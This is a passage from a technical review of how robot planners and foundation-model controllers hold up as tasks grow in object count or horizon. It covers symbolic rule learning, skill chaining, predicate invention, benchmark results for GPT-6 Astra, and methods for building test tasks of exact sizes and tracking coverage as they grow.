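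Chen and colleagues also tested two versions of SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters. One was the released model, and the other was trained further on 2,500 episodes of the original benchmark, not on BISON's demonstrations. Neither completed any of the test tasks, but both received camera images and text, while every other system received processed states. In a separate check, the further-trained version could move a single block only if the block and its target lay in the same area as in training. Because it had trouble with even one block, we can learn little from its results about what happens between three and ten blocks.

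### Goals that interfere with each other

Chen and colleagues prove that BISON's rules can work for any number of objects under two conditions. The robot must be able to achieve the facts in the goal one at a time, in any order, without undoing the others. A policy for any single fact must also never have to cover more than a fixed number of states, C, however large the task is. For every domain and every C, some finite set of demonstrations then yields rules that solve all such tasks.

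The proof depends on the renaming step. If names are ignored, there are only finitely many kinds of single fact and finitely many action sequences of bounded length that achieve them. One demonstration of each kind supplies the necessary rules, and the robot can then achieve the goal one fact at a time. The bound on the number of rules grows exponentially with C, but the learned policy for the Blocks task needs only two rules.

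Delivering blocks to separate spots meets both conditions, but building towers meets neither. If the goal is "A on B and B on C" and the robot stacks A on B first, it has to take A off before it can move B. Reaching the bottom block also takes more moves in a taller tower, so no single value of the bound C covers every height. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the standard blocks world.

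It covers only the symbolic rules. It also says nothing about whether a particular set of 200 demonstrations is sufficient.

### Plans that no motion can carry out

Chen and colleagues also assume the downward refinement property, from Bacchus and Yang (1994), to get from a correct symbolic plan to a working robot. The property holds if every solution to the symbolic task can be carried out by some physical motion. In Chen and colleagues' version, each movement must either leave the facts unchanged or change them as the rules specify.

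A crowded table can violate the planning domain's assumptions. A can may count as clear even when its neighbours block every grasp. The arm may also knock over one can while carrying another, which changes facts that, under the domain's definition of the action, should stay the same.

BISON's rules cannot react to a blocked grasp. They may keep selecting the can as long as the facts list it as clear, whereas a two-level planner with search can look for another plan.

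An engineer could instead add a fact such as "can y blocks can x" and let BISON learn to clear the way. This repairs the description but may break the theorem's second condition, because if more cans block each target as crowding increases, reaching one target takes more steps.

### Joining skills end to end

A sequence of skills can fail even if each skill works alone. *LodeStar* (2025) describes "hand-off" failures, in which one skill ends in a state that the next skill can't handle. For example, an arm might grasp a mug firmly but at an angle from which it can't set it down. *Long-VLA* (2025) found this problem in vision-language-action models on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of task chains. The models did worse on a subtask when it followed others than when it started from a familiar state.

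Skills can be chained with little loss at the hand-offs. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) reports on a simple pick-and-lift task divided into three skills. They succeeded in 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the attempts that reached them, which gives 86% for the whole chain. Each rate was within three percentage points of the skill's success rate when tested alone, which is evidence that the hand-offs were smooth. The 86% alone is not, because the success rate of any chain is the product of such rates.

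A single policy for the whole task had a higher average success rate, 91%, but one of its 15 training runs ended at zero, while the worst chain reached 67%. Someone who can train only once might reasonably prefer the chain.

One way to avoid bad hand-offs is to choose each skill's details with the later skills in mind. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a planner called STAP that does this for a given sequence of skills. Each skill comes with a learned function Q that estimates its chance of success from state s with parameters a, such as the position of a grasp. The planner chooses all the parameters together to maximise

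Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H).

Suppose gripping a cup by the rim lifts it 99% of the time but leaves only a 30% chance of fitting it under a low shelf. A side grip lifts it 93% of the time and then leaves a 90% chance of fitting it, so both steps succeed about 84% of the time, compared with 30% for the rim grip. A planner that chose one skill at a time would still use the rim grip, because it is more likely to lift the cup.

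The skills are trained separately, so a longer sequence needs no new training, but errors in the estimates compound as the sequence grows. If each estimate is 5% too high, the product for ten skills is 63% too high. This wouldn't change the choice of grip if all options had the same error, but options that lead to unfamiliar states may have larger errors.

STAP also takes the order of the skills as given, and choosing a different grip can't fix a wrong order. Agia's second system, Text2Motion, has a language model propose sequences of skills and uses similar estimates to check whether the robot can carry them out.

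### Skills centred on one object

Another way to make skills reusable is to start each one from a familiar position. *Generalizable Hierarchical Skill Learning via Object-Centric Representation* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents GSL, a system that removes the gripper's movement toward the object from every demonstration. A conventional motion planner brings the gripper close to the object, and the skill begins there. The system also records the gripper's path relative to the object instead of the room. At test time, a vision-language model picks the next skill and object, and the motion network receives the shape of that object alone.

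The system learned to press single buttons from three demonstrations per task, and then had to press four in a row. It succeeded in 95%, 90% and 85% of runs on three versions of the four-button task. The other systems had 100 demonstrations per task. The best of these reached 76%, 49% and 37%, and most scored close to zero. RVT-2 succeeded in every run with a single button but never completed a sequence of four. As with the doors, an end-to-end policy can do each part of a task reliably and still fail when the goal contains more parts.

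Zhao and colleagues also tested a version whose skills include the approach. It pressed one button in 65% of runs and four in 20%, close to the 18% expected if each of the four presses independently had a 65% chance of success. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 runs, but they suggest that the longer task failed more often mainly because it repeated an already unreliable skill.

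GSL is designed for skills that involve one object, which the vision system must outline correctly. On some drawer tasks, the segmentation model outlined the whole cabinet, so the motion network's input didn't show which drawer to open. GSL scored 0% on two of the drawer tasks. On one of these, an older system that doesn't divide the work this way scored 82%. Pushing a block into a marked area also doesn't fit GSL's design, because the right path depends on both the block and the area.

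*Triplet2Track* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a task as a change in the relation between two particular objects, such as "red block on yellow block". It builds a graph of the changes seen in videos of people doing the task, and a vision-language model may choose only steps in this graph. A second network predicts how points on the objects should move, and a third turns these predictions into arm movements.

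On a real arm, the system averaged 74.8% across seven test settings with up to 12 steps, compared with 30.4% for the best alternative. In 66.7% of runs, it stacked three blocks in an order that appeared in the human videos but not in its robot demonstrations, while a fine-tuned vision-language-action model scored 0%. Without the graph, success at stacking fell to 25%, and success at balancing a scale with weights fell from 78.6% to 0%.

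The graph names particular objects, whereas BISON's rules use variables. Adding a fourth block to the graph would require recording new videos. Liu and colleagues list tasks outside the graph among the system's limitations, and they did not test it with more objects.

### Symbols learned from demonstrations

BISON's domain already contains the right predicates, whereas IVNTR, a system built by Li and colleagues, has to learn them. To invent a predicate, IVNTR guesses a list with one entry per skill: +1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it leaves the predicate unchanged. The list implies whether the predicate's value should differ between the scenes before and after each skill. IVNTR then trains a neural classifier on the demonstrations to reproduce those differences. A large error suggests that the guess was wrong, so IVNTR tries another. Finally, it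 keeps the set of predicates that makes planning most effective.

The list depends only on the skills, and the classifier takes only its predicate's arguments as input, so both still work when there are more objects. On unseen tasks in six domains, IVNTR averaged 77%, while most existing approaches scored below 35%.

The search for predicates grows quickly with the number of skills, because M skills allow 3^M lists, which is 81 for four skills and 59,049 for ten. UniPred, from *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, has a language model propose the lists and uses the classifier's error to correct its proposals. It learned three to four times faster than methods that start from data alone.

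UniPred also drops IVNTR's assumption that a skill always has the same effects on the objects it names. This assumption fails as objects are added. In UniPred's table-cleaning task, the robot must remove every toy before it wipes the table. Picking up the second toy makes "no toys on the table" true if there were two toys but not if there were three, so no fixed effect of "pick up a toy" is right in both cases. UniPred learns the simple fact "this toy is on the table" and computes "no toys on the table" from it, so the result stays correct for any number of toys.

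IVNTR and UniPred are each tested on only slightly larger versions of their papers' example tasks, with one extra platform for IVNTR and one extra toy for UniPred. These tests cannot show how fast reliability falls as more objects are added.

The two systems also check their plans against a known transition function, a program that predicts exactly what each skill does. If that program leaves out friction or a collision, a plan can pass the check and still fail on the robot.

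### What people still supply

| System | Supplied by people | Size in training | Size in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | Intermediate goals, their dependencies, controllers | 2 doors to open | 4 and 6 doors |
| BISON | Domain, labelling function | 3 objects | 1 to 10 objects |
| GSL | List of skills | 1 button | 4 buttons |
| Triplet2Track | List of relations, human videos of the new orders | 3 blocks to stack | 3 blocks, new order |
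| IVNTR | Object types, controllers, goal predicates and unchanging predicates, transition function | 1 platform | 2 platforms |
| UniPred | The same as IVNTR | 2 toys | 3 toys |

The sizes are not comparable across rows because pressing a button is much easier than moving a platform. BISON has the widest range of object counts, but it also has the advantage of receiving processed states from a simulator.

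On a real robot, the planner's facts about the scene have to come from cameras. When Zhao and colleagues gave GSL correct outlines by hand, its success rose by 20 percentage points on a tea-making task and by 30 on fetching a hammer from a drawer. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a small network that classifies the relation between two objects was 84.3% accurate overall, but it often reported changes that disappeared a few frames later. When a larger model checked each suspected change, accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the computation for a run took 32 seconds instead of a few milliseconds. The small network classifies every ordered pair of objects, so it has 6 pairs to classify with three objects and 90 with ten.

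## Do general-purpose foundation models remove the problem?

A general-purpose foundation model is trained on text about block towers, kitchens and planning algorithms before it controls a robot. It may need less help from people than the planners described so far, and a task larger than any in a robot dataset may still resemble something in its training data.

By late 2026, general-purpose foundation models could complete chains of up to 16 skills in simulation. But on a benchmark of progressively longer tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 90% on tasks with one object placement to 39% on tasks with ten.

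### Writing out long plans

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave language models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of discs must be moved to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing any disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models solved small puzzles reliably, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Giving them the algorithm barely helped. The number of moves was only part of the difficulty, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out the 31 moves for five discs but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.

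Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more text than the models could output, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models solved the fifteen-disc puzzle.

These objections explain part of the collapse. At roughly ten tokens per move, a fifteen-disc solution needs about 330,000 tokens, well over the 64,000 limit. But a ten-disc solution needs only about 10,000, and models failed at that size too. The success with programs is also weak evidence of planning, because many programming textbooks contain the solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

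In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to look up a few words each turn and keep a running total. Models that made almost no mistakes on a single turn still failed over many turns. Mistakes also made further mistakes more likely, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this compounding of errors, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

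In the p^H model of independent errors, success falls to one half at a length of

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

That gives 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on short tasks can therefore let a model manage tasks ten times as long.

Writing a program instead of a plan has become more powerful since then. The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the planning competition's domains work on tasks with thousands of objects. It can also work out the rules of an unfamiliar domain. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model turned the games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure pools levels from different games,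 so it cannot show how performance changes as any one game gets larger.

### Chains of up to sixteen skills

The largest study of a general-purpose model as a robot controller is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), from SenseTime and its partners. It tested GPT-6 Astra on twelve benchmarks. Before each task, the model used any demonstrations the benchmark provided to write notes, reference movements and code for itself. Its weights never changed. The model then attempted new episodes, first within the benchmark's normal limit on movement steps and then with up to ten times that limit.

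The table shows success rates on six of the benchmarks. Earlier results are the best published ones under the normal limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best earlier result | Normal limit | Up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | Short chains of skills in cluttered scenes | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LIBERO-PRO | Familiar tasks with changed scenes or instructions | 92.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
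| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Chains of 9 to 16 skills | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| RoboDojo | Precise and long tasks with two arms | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| BEHAVIOR | Long household activities | 14.8% | 37.0% | – |
| LHPR-VLN | Navigation with several stages | 5.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% |

The widely reported scores of 100% and 99.3% therefore depend on the larger step limit, although the scores under the normal limit are almost as high. LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Long++ show little about size shift, because LIBERO-PRO disturbs familiar tasks without making them larger, and the tasks in LIBERO-Long++ involve only two main objects or fixtures, such as a moka pot and a stove.

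LIBERO-Ultra-Long is more informative because the model's package came only from demonstrations of single skills. The model had to combine these skills into chains longer than any in the demonstrations, and it completed 89 of 90 when allowed enough steps. Changing the order also made little difference to GPT-6 Astra on LIBERO-Long++, where it solved 98% of tasks in their original order and 97% in a new order. The vision-language-action model π0.5 solved 83% in the original order and none in the new one.

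However, the test supplies the order of the skills and the positions of the objects, so it measures whether the model can carry out a long plan but not whether it can find one. It also has no series of tasks that gradually increase in length. The short and long LIBERO tasks use different scenes, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of task length.

Giving the model ten times as many steps helped much less in LHPR-VLN. Cai and colleagues describe episodes in which the model got stuck on the way to an intermediate destination, lost track of its route and wandered without making progress. On other long tasks, it undid its own work. In one RoboDojo episode, it hung a pair of headphones on their stand, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled them off.

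### From one placement to ten

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of simulated pick-and-place tasks, varies the horizon. A typical series starts with "put the carrot on the plate" and adds one placement at a time, up to ten. The robot, the kind of skill and the size of the objects stay the same. GPT-6 Astra controls the arm by choosing one tool call at a time, such as closing the gripper or moving it to a position.

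The next table combines the benchmark's three suites. "Robot policy" refers to vision-language-action models trained mostly on single placements. In the "guided" version, the simulator gives the policy the correct next placement and checks when it is done. The last column is p^H, where p is GPT-6 Astra's success rate on single placements.

| Placements | Episodes | Robot policy | Robot policy, guided | GPT-6 Astra | p^H for GPT-6 Astra |
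|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 85% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 368 | 27% | 65% | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | 336 | 7% | 43% | 76% | 72% |
| 4 | 256 | 4% | 26% | 65% | 64% |
| 5 | 216 | 0% | 11% | 52% | 58% |
| 6 | 184 | 3% | 14% | 49% | 52% |
| 8 | 144 | 0% | 8% | 38% | 41% |
| 10 | 136 | 1% | 3% | 39% | 33% |

The robot policy succeeds at a single placement 85% of the time, but its success rate falls to 27% when the instruction contains a second placement. If having to repeat the step were the only problem, it would succeed on 73% of two-placement tasks. The guided version reaches 65%, so most of the extra loss comes from the longer instruction.

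GPT-6 Astra's success declines gradually, and p^H stays within six percentage points of it at every length in the table. At nine placements (not in the table), the model succeeds 32% of the time and p^H predicts 37%. Independent failures would produce this pattern. But the match may be partly coincidental, because failures cluster in particular episodes. In the largest suite, GPT-6 Astra completed 76% of the individual placements on ten-placement tasks. If placements had succeeded independently at that rate, only 6% of episodes would have succeeded, but 35% did.

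Planning in the narrow sense was a smaller obstacle than tracking progress or reaching objects. In a separate test on still images, GPT-6 Astra split 91.7% of instructions into exactly the right placements. This is an easy form of planning, because the instructions usually name every object and destination, and the model never has to work out that one object blocks another. To test progress tracking, the researchers asked which placements were already complete, and the model got all of them right in only 53.2% of images. During the robot episodes, it most often failed because it did not reach the target object.

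In many of the series, each extra placement also adds an object, so longer tasks involve more objects. Two groups of tasks in the largest suite partly separate these effects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 54% of the time when the robot had to put up to ten objects on a plate or towel, and 75% of the time when it had to move at most three objects from place to place, also for up to ten placements. The tasks in the second group are slightly longer on average, which suggests that the extra objects cause part of the decline in success. But in a third group, with three objects and seven to ten placements, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 40% of the time, so long tasks can be hard even with few objects.

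These results come from favourable conditions. The simulator gives GPT-6 Astra exact depth measurements and pauses while the model computes. *LADDER* tested only other systems on real robots, with at most five placements.

### Plugs, plates and puzzle rings

Many robot failures are unrelated to the size of the task. In tests on eight real robots, GPT-6 Astra was given written instructions but no demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials that involved picking up and placing rigid objects, but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Inserting a plug involves only one plug and one socket, so these failures show a lack of precision or touch and can't be used to judge how the model handles more objects.

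Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a similar split among newer models. Each model practised for five episodes per task, kept its notes and code, and then controlled a simulated humanoid in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing melodies on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But in 90 episodes with one dish each, the models together got only 5 dishes into the dishwasher, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

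The rooms, lighting, layouts and task details change from scene to scene, so a high score shows that a model copes with unfamiliar scenes. Artificial Analysis does not grade the tasks by size, so the score does not measure how well a model would handle a longer melody or a second dish.

*Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes some tasks that vary in length. Its 410 task environments include puzzles, locks and household chores. In the Tower of Hanoi tasks, a robot has to carry rings from peg to peg, and the shortest solutions take 1, 3, 9 and 31 moves. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a selection of 100 tasks, with four starting conditions per task and up to two attempts per condition.

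With the five groups of tasks weighted equally, GPT-6 Astra solved 20% of conditions and Opus 5.5 solved 36%. GPT-6 Astra solved half of the conditions on the standard Hanoi boards with a gripper, but only 9% on a set of similar boards with a robot hand. Models could already write out all 31 moves by 2025, so planning is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Many of the recorded failures were misplaced rings or parts pushed into each other.

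The published results only compare success rates on the easier and harder halves of the tasks, without giving a rate for each number of moves. In the Hanoi group, GPT-6 Astra solved 61% of the easier conditions and 20% of the harder ones. However, the difficulty score also rises when a task uses a robot hand, so the gap reflects both length and dexterity.

A larger problem with the test is that its task descriptions did not fully disclose some rules and tolerances, such as how hard the robot may press on a lock. Chen and colleagues found that 574 of GPT-6 Astra's 645 failed attempts involved one of these. The model may have broken rules it was not fully given, so its low scores are poor evidence of a limit on planning.

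### Time and money

Simulator scores don't reflect how slowly these models act. RoboDojo's normal limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, but GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing per episode. On a real humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run computing, and one manipulation trial took over an hour. Extra attempts also carry risks on real hardware, where motors overheated, collisions stopped trials, and some dropped objects were out of reach. Raising the step limit tenfold increased the RoboDojo score from 28% to 82%, but there is no practical equivalent on a real robot.

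Slow decisions can cause failures that more attempts cannot repair. Cai and colleagues built a simulated flat in which time keeps running while the model thinks. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but turned it off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. In another, it opened a refrigerator to store milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. A faster model could still make this second mistake, because it came from losing track of the task rather than from slowness.

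Longer tasks also take more time and money. An episode of LIBERO-Long++ took about one million tokens and 53 minutes, and one of LIBERO-Ultra-Long took about nine million tokens and 111 minutes. At the researchers' rough price of $1 per million tokens, that is about $1 and $9 per episode. About 98% of the tokens were cached input, mostly text that the model was rereading. The model rereads the episode's record at each decision, and the record keeps growing, so the amount of rereading can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

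*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, which sells robot evaluations and combines public benchmarks into an index, predicts that the cost per completed task will fall quickly. It reports that on the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes one task in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace since September, a model will finish nine in ten a year later, for about $12 each.

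The projected price is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. At one success in ten attempts, $115 per completed task means each attempt costs about $11.50. If attempts cost the same and nine in ten succeed, each completed task costs about $13. The forecast therefore depends on the success rate, which Playground extrapolates from three months of unusually fast progress. If progress instead followed the slower pace of the previous two years, Playground projects that the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks.

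The index supports the claim that models are improving quickly, but its headline figure, a more than ninefold gain in three months, is easy to misread because it refers to the odds that the leading system outscores another on the same benchmark. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Artificial Analysis's separate test ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, as the index does. Neither the index nor that test measures how success changes with object count or horizon.

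### Familiar tasks or tests that stop too soon

These results may mean that broad training has turned most larger tasks into new combinations of familiar parts. LIBERO-Ultra-Long supports this reading, since GPT-6 Astra chained up to 16 skills after studying them only one at a time. Its success on pick-and-place tasks also declines gradually as they get longer, which is easier to fix than a collapse. If its success on one placement rose from 90% to 99%, the p^H model would predict 90% success on ten placements instead of 33%. Newer models may already be closer to that. Playground rates GPT-6.2 Astra 317 points above GPT-6 Astra, or about six times the odds of outscoring a rival. However, the length series in *LADDER* covers only the older model.

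But some of that familiarity comes from the benchmarks. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 71% of the time without demonstrations and 91% after studying them. In RoboDojo, it did worst on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own. A robot in a new workplace will often have no demonstrations, and the model's success there may depend more on what it learned in its original training.

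The other reading is that most of these tests stop before size becomes the main difficulty. A task of sixteen skills in a known order is short compared with those in the symbolic benchmarks, where plans can take more than a thousand steps. The pick-and-place series stops at ten placements because the robot's workspace cannot hold more objects without some of them blocking grasps, and GPT-6 Astra already fails most tasks of that length. The decline on pick-and-place tasks therefore begins well within the tested range. The LIBERO scores are close to 100%, so we cannot tell from them where a decline would begin on LIBERO's tasks.

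Under both readings, a model with reliable skills should easily handle a long list of separate placements. The readings differ most on tasks where the robot has to discover the order itself and an early mistake blocks later steps. The six-piece locks in *Embodied Playground* have this structure, but their contact rules caused so many failures that the results cannot show which reading is right.

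## How should larger test tasks be built, and how should success be traced as they grow?

To measure the effect of size, a test should increase the number of objects or the horizon while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Many popular tests instead change the lighting, the camera or the wording of the instruction but keep the task the same size as in training, so a planner can pass them and still fail on a task with one more block.

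### What common test splits leave out

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR-Gen, a list of 22 ways in which a test task can differ from a base task such as "put carrot on plate". It groups them by whether they change the image, the instruction, the behaviour the task requires, or some combination. Dimmer lighting changes only the image, while replacing the carrot with a courgette changes all three.

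Gao and colleagues' list of axes does not include size. Two of the axes cover added objects, one for distractors that leave the right behaviour unchanged and one for scene changes, such as clutter, that affect it. Neither involves raising the number of objects step by step. Gao and colleagues also set aside generalisation that is specific to long tasks, such as doing the subtasks in a new order. They applied their list to some longer tasks on a two-armed robot, but none of the axes varies task length.

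LIBERO-Plus changes the layout, camera, lighting or wording of LIBERO's simulated tasks, but not the number of skills they require. These changes are useful because, as *ELMO* (2026) argues, models can solve the standard tasks by shortcuts, such as guessing the goal from the initial layout or from what the gripper is near. *ELMO* introduces a vision-language-action model and tests it on LIBERO-Plus and on a block benchmark designed to rule out these shortcuts. On the block benchmark, the model succeeded 38.6% of the time, while every baseline stayed below 5%. Adding objects to a task doesn't remove a shortcut, so a test of larger tasks should pair each starting layout with several goals.

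X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks. The best policy succeeded 53.9% of the time under familiar conditions and 34.3% under shifted ones. For tasks that test manipulation, the benchmark randomises only the background, the lighting and the table surface, so a stacking task in that group has the same number of blocks under both conditions.

X2Real also has three deliberately hard tasks, including a stack of 15 blocks and a five-layer Tower of Hanoi. But its developers collected over 20,000 training demonstrations for them, so 15 blocks is a familiar size for a policy trained on those demonstrations. The stacking task also has only one size, so it can't show where between three and 15 blocks a planner starts to fail.

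### Generating tasks with an exact number of objects

In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) define a task's size as its total number of objects and measure coverage separately at each size. This total doesn't specify how many objects of each kind to include.

Their clearest example is Childsnack, the domain about serving sandwiches. The program that generates its tasks, called an instance generator, does not accept a total number of objects as an input. Instead it takes the number of children c, trays t and sandwiches s. For each child it also creates a portion of bread and a portion of filling, so each child accounts for three objects, and it always adds three tables. It returns an error if there are fewer sandwiches than children. A task with n objects therefore has to satisfy

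n = 3c + t + s + 3, with c ≤ s.

A constraint solver, a program that finds values meeting such conditions, lists the possible inputs. With at least one child, tray and sandwich, the smallest task has 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8 objects. For 12 objects there are six combinations:

| Children | Trays | Sandwiches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 + 5 + 1 + 3 = 12 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 12 |
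| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 12 |

Gros and colleagues pick one combination at random, with equal probability, and pass it to the generator. They also pick random values for any inputs that don't affect the count, such as the share of children with an allergy.

Choosing combinations this way keeps the number of children to feed low. Five of the six combinations have only one child. With 60 objects, the 378 combinations have between 1 and 14 children, but only about 5 on average. On average, about 42 of the 60 objects are trays and sandwiches, most of which the planner doesn't need. So the amount of work grows slowly in this test, while the number of objects the planner can ignore grows fast. A generator that kept one tray and exactly one sandwich per child would produce much longer plans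 at the same object count, and probably a different curve.

### Following coverage until it collapses

With tasks of any exact size available, the test runs as a loop:

1. Start at one object, and skip any size for which no task exists.
2. Generate a random task of the current size and run the policy on it. The policy succeeds if it reaches the goal within a step limit.
3. Repeat step 2 until the estimate of coverage at this size is precise enough, here within five percentage points at 90% confidence.
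4. Add one object and return to step 2. Stop when coverage has been below 30% at two sizes in a row.

The test requires two low results in a row so that a single bad size doesn't end it. The output is a curve of coverage against object count, which Gros and colleagues summarise with two numbers. Scale is the largest size the policy reaches before coverage drops below 30% for good, as defined in step 4. SumCov is the sum of the coverages at all sizes up to Scale, which is roughly the area under the curve.

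Scale and SumCov can rank planners differently. Suppose one planner solves every task with up to 20 objects and no larger tasks, while another solves 40% of tasks at every size up to 50 objects and no larger tasks. Their Scales are 20 and 50, but both have a SumCov of 20. The first planner is the better choice for someone who needs a robot to clear 15 blocks without supervision, despite its lower Scale.

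When Gros and colleagues ran the same Blocksworld policy on the 2023 planning competition's tasks, the results no longer showed a gradual decline. The competition's 30 medium tasks have 35 to 150 blocks, so if they were evenly spaced, they would be about four blocks apart. A policy whose coverage falls from 90% to 30% between 40 and 60 blocks would be tested on about five tasks in that range. With only one task at a given size, coverage is either 0% or 100%, so the plot jumps between the two and has long gaps.

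In a test like this, the step limit itself can cause failures as tasks grow. In Blocksworld the limit is 120 + n steps for n blocks, but a task can require up to 4(n − 1) skills, which exceeds the limit from 42 blocks onwards. At 59 blocks the limit is 179 and the hardest tasks need 232 skills, so even a perfect planner would fail them. Few random tasks may be that long, but a policy that wastes some moves is also more likely to hit the limit as tasks grow. If the limit were a fixed multiple of the shortest plan's length, or of n where nobody can compute the shortest plan, a drop in coverage would be easier to attribute to the planner.

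The method also needs domains where coverage falls as tasks grow. Gros and colleagues left out Spanner and Miconic, where every trained policy solved every task, and Floortile, where no policy solved any. They ended one Ferry test at 150 objects because coverage had levelled off above the threshold, so the Scale of 148 for that policy mostly reflects where the test ended.

### One training run, three verdicts

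A training run produces many policies, because the network changes with every pass through the training data. Developers keep the one that does best on validation tasks, a separate set used only for this choice. Gros and colleagues trained graph networks for 100 passes and compared three ways of choosing:

- **Loss.** Compare the network's estimates with an optimal planner's answers on 12 fixed tasks that are slightly larger than the training tasks. For Blocksworld, training uses 7 to 14 blocks and validation 15 to 17.
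- **Fixed coverage.** Run the policy on the same 12 tasks and count how many it solves.
- **Growing coverage.** Start one object above the largest training task, run the policy on ten new tasks, add an object, and continue until coverage drops below 30%. The score is the sum of the coverages.

All three methods chose from the same training run, so differences in the table come only from the choice.

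| Domain | Scale, loss | Scale, fixed coverage | Scale, growing coverage | SumCov, loss | SumCov, fixed coverage | SumCov, growing coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 | 45.4 | 18.0 | 52.3 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 | 72.2 | 37.7 | 99.3 |
| Satellite | 25 | 27 | 32 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 41.3 |
| Childsnack | 67 | 54 | 95 | 37.1 | 26.5 | 51.6 |
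| Rovers | 15 | 27 | 32 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 16.3 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 54.0 |
| VisitAll | 64 | 196 | 484 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 17.1 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 15.3 |

In Blocksworld, researchers would report that this network generalises to 24 blocks if they validated by fixed coverage, 56 if they used the loss, and 59 if they used growing tasks. A published limit on how far a design generalises may therefore depend as much on which policy was selected as on the design.

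Fixed coverage probably does badly in Blocksworld because 12 tasks are too few and too easy. Once a policy solves all 12, no later policy can score higher, so the procedure keeps the first one even if a later one could handle 50 blocks. The loss can still differ between such policies, but it measures how closely the network matches the planner's numbers, and a policy can choose well without matching them closely. The order is reversed in Transport, where fixed coverage (37) beats the loss (23). Growing tasks did best in all nine domains, though in Blocksworld the gain over the loss is small. The table gives only one figure for each method and domain, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

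The rows are hard to compare. VisitAll has the largest Scale, 484, but a SumCov of only 17.1, because its tasks are square grids, which come in only 21 sizes from 4 to 484 cells. In Logistics, two of the three policies have a Scale no higher than 15, the size of the largest training tasks, so their problem is not specific to larger tasks. The logical limit of standard graph networks in that domain may explain it.

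Growing validation took about eight times as long as fixed coverage, but the extra time is spent only during training. It also doesn't need a planner to solve the validation tasks first, whereas calculating the loss does. The optimal planner that supplied those solutions was limited to 20 minutes and 64 GB of memory per task, which rules out using the loss on large tasks.

### Keeping sizes apart

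Gros and colleagues warn that training and validation must not share any task sizes. If they do, the policy with the best validation score may have learned to handle only sizes up to the largest shared size.

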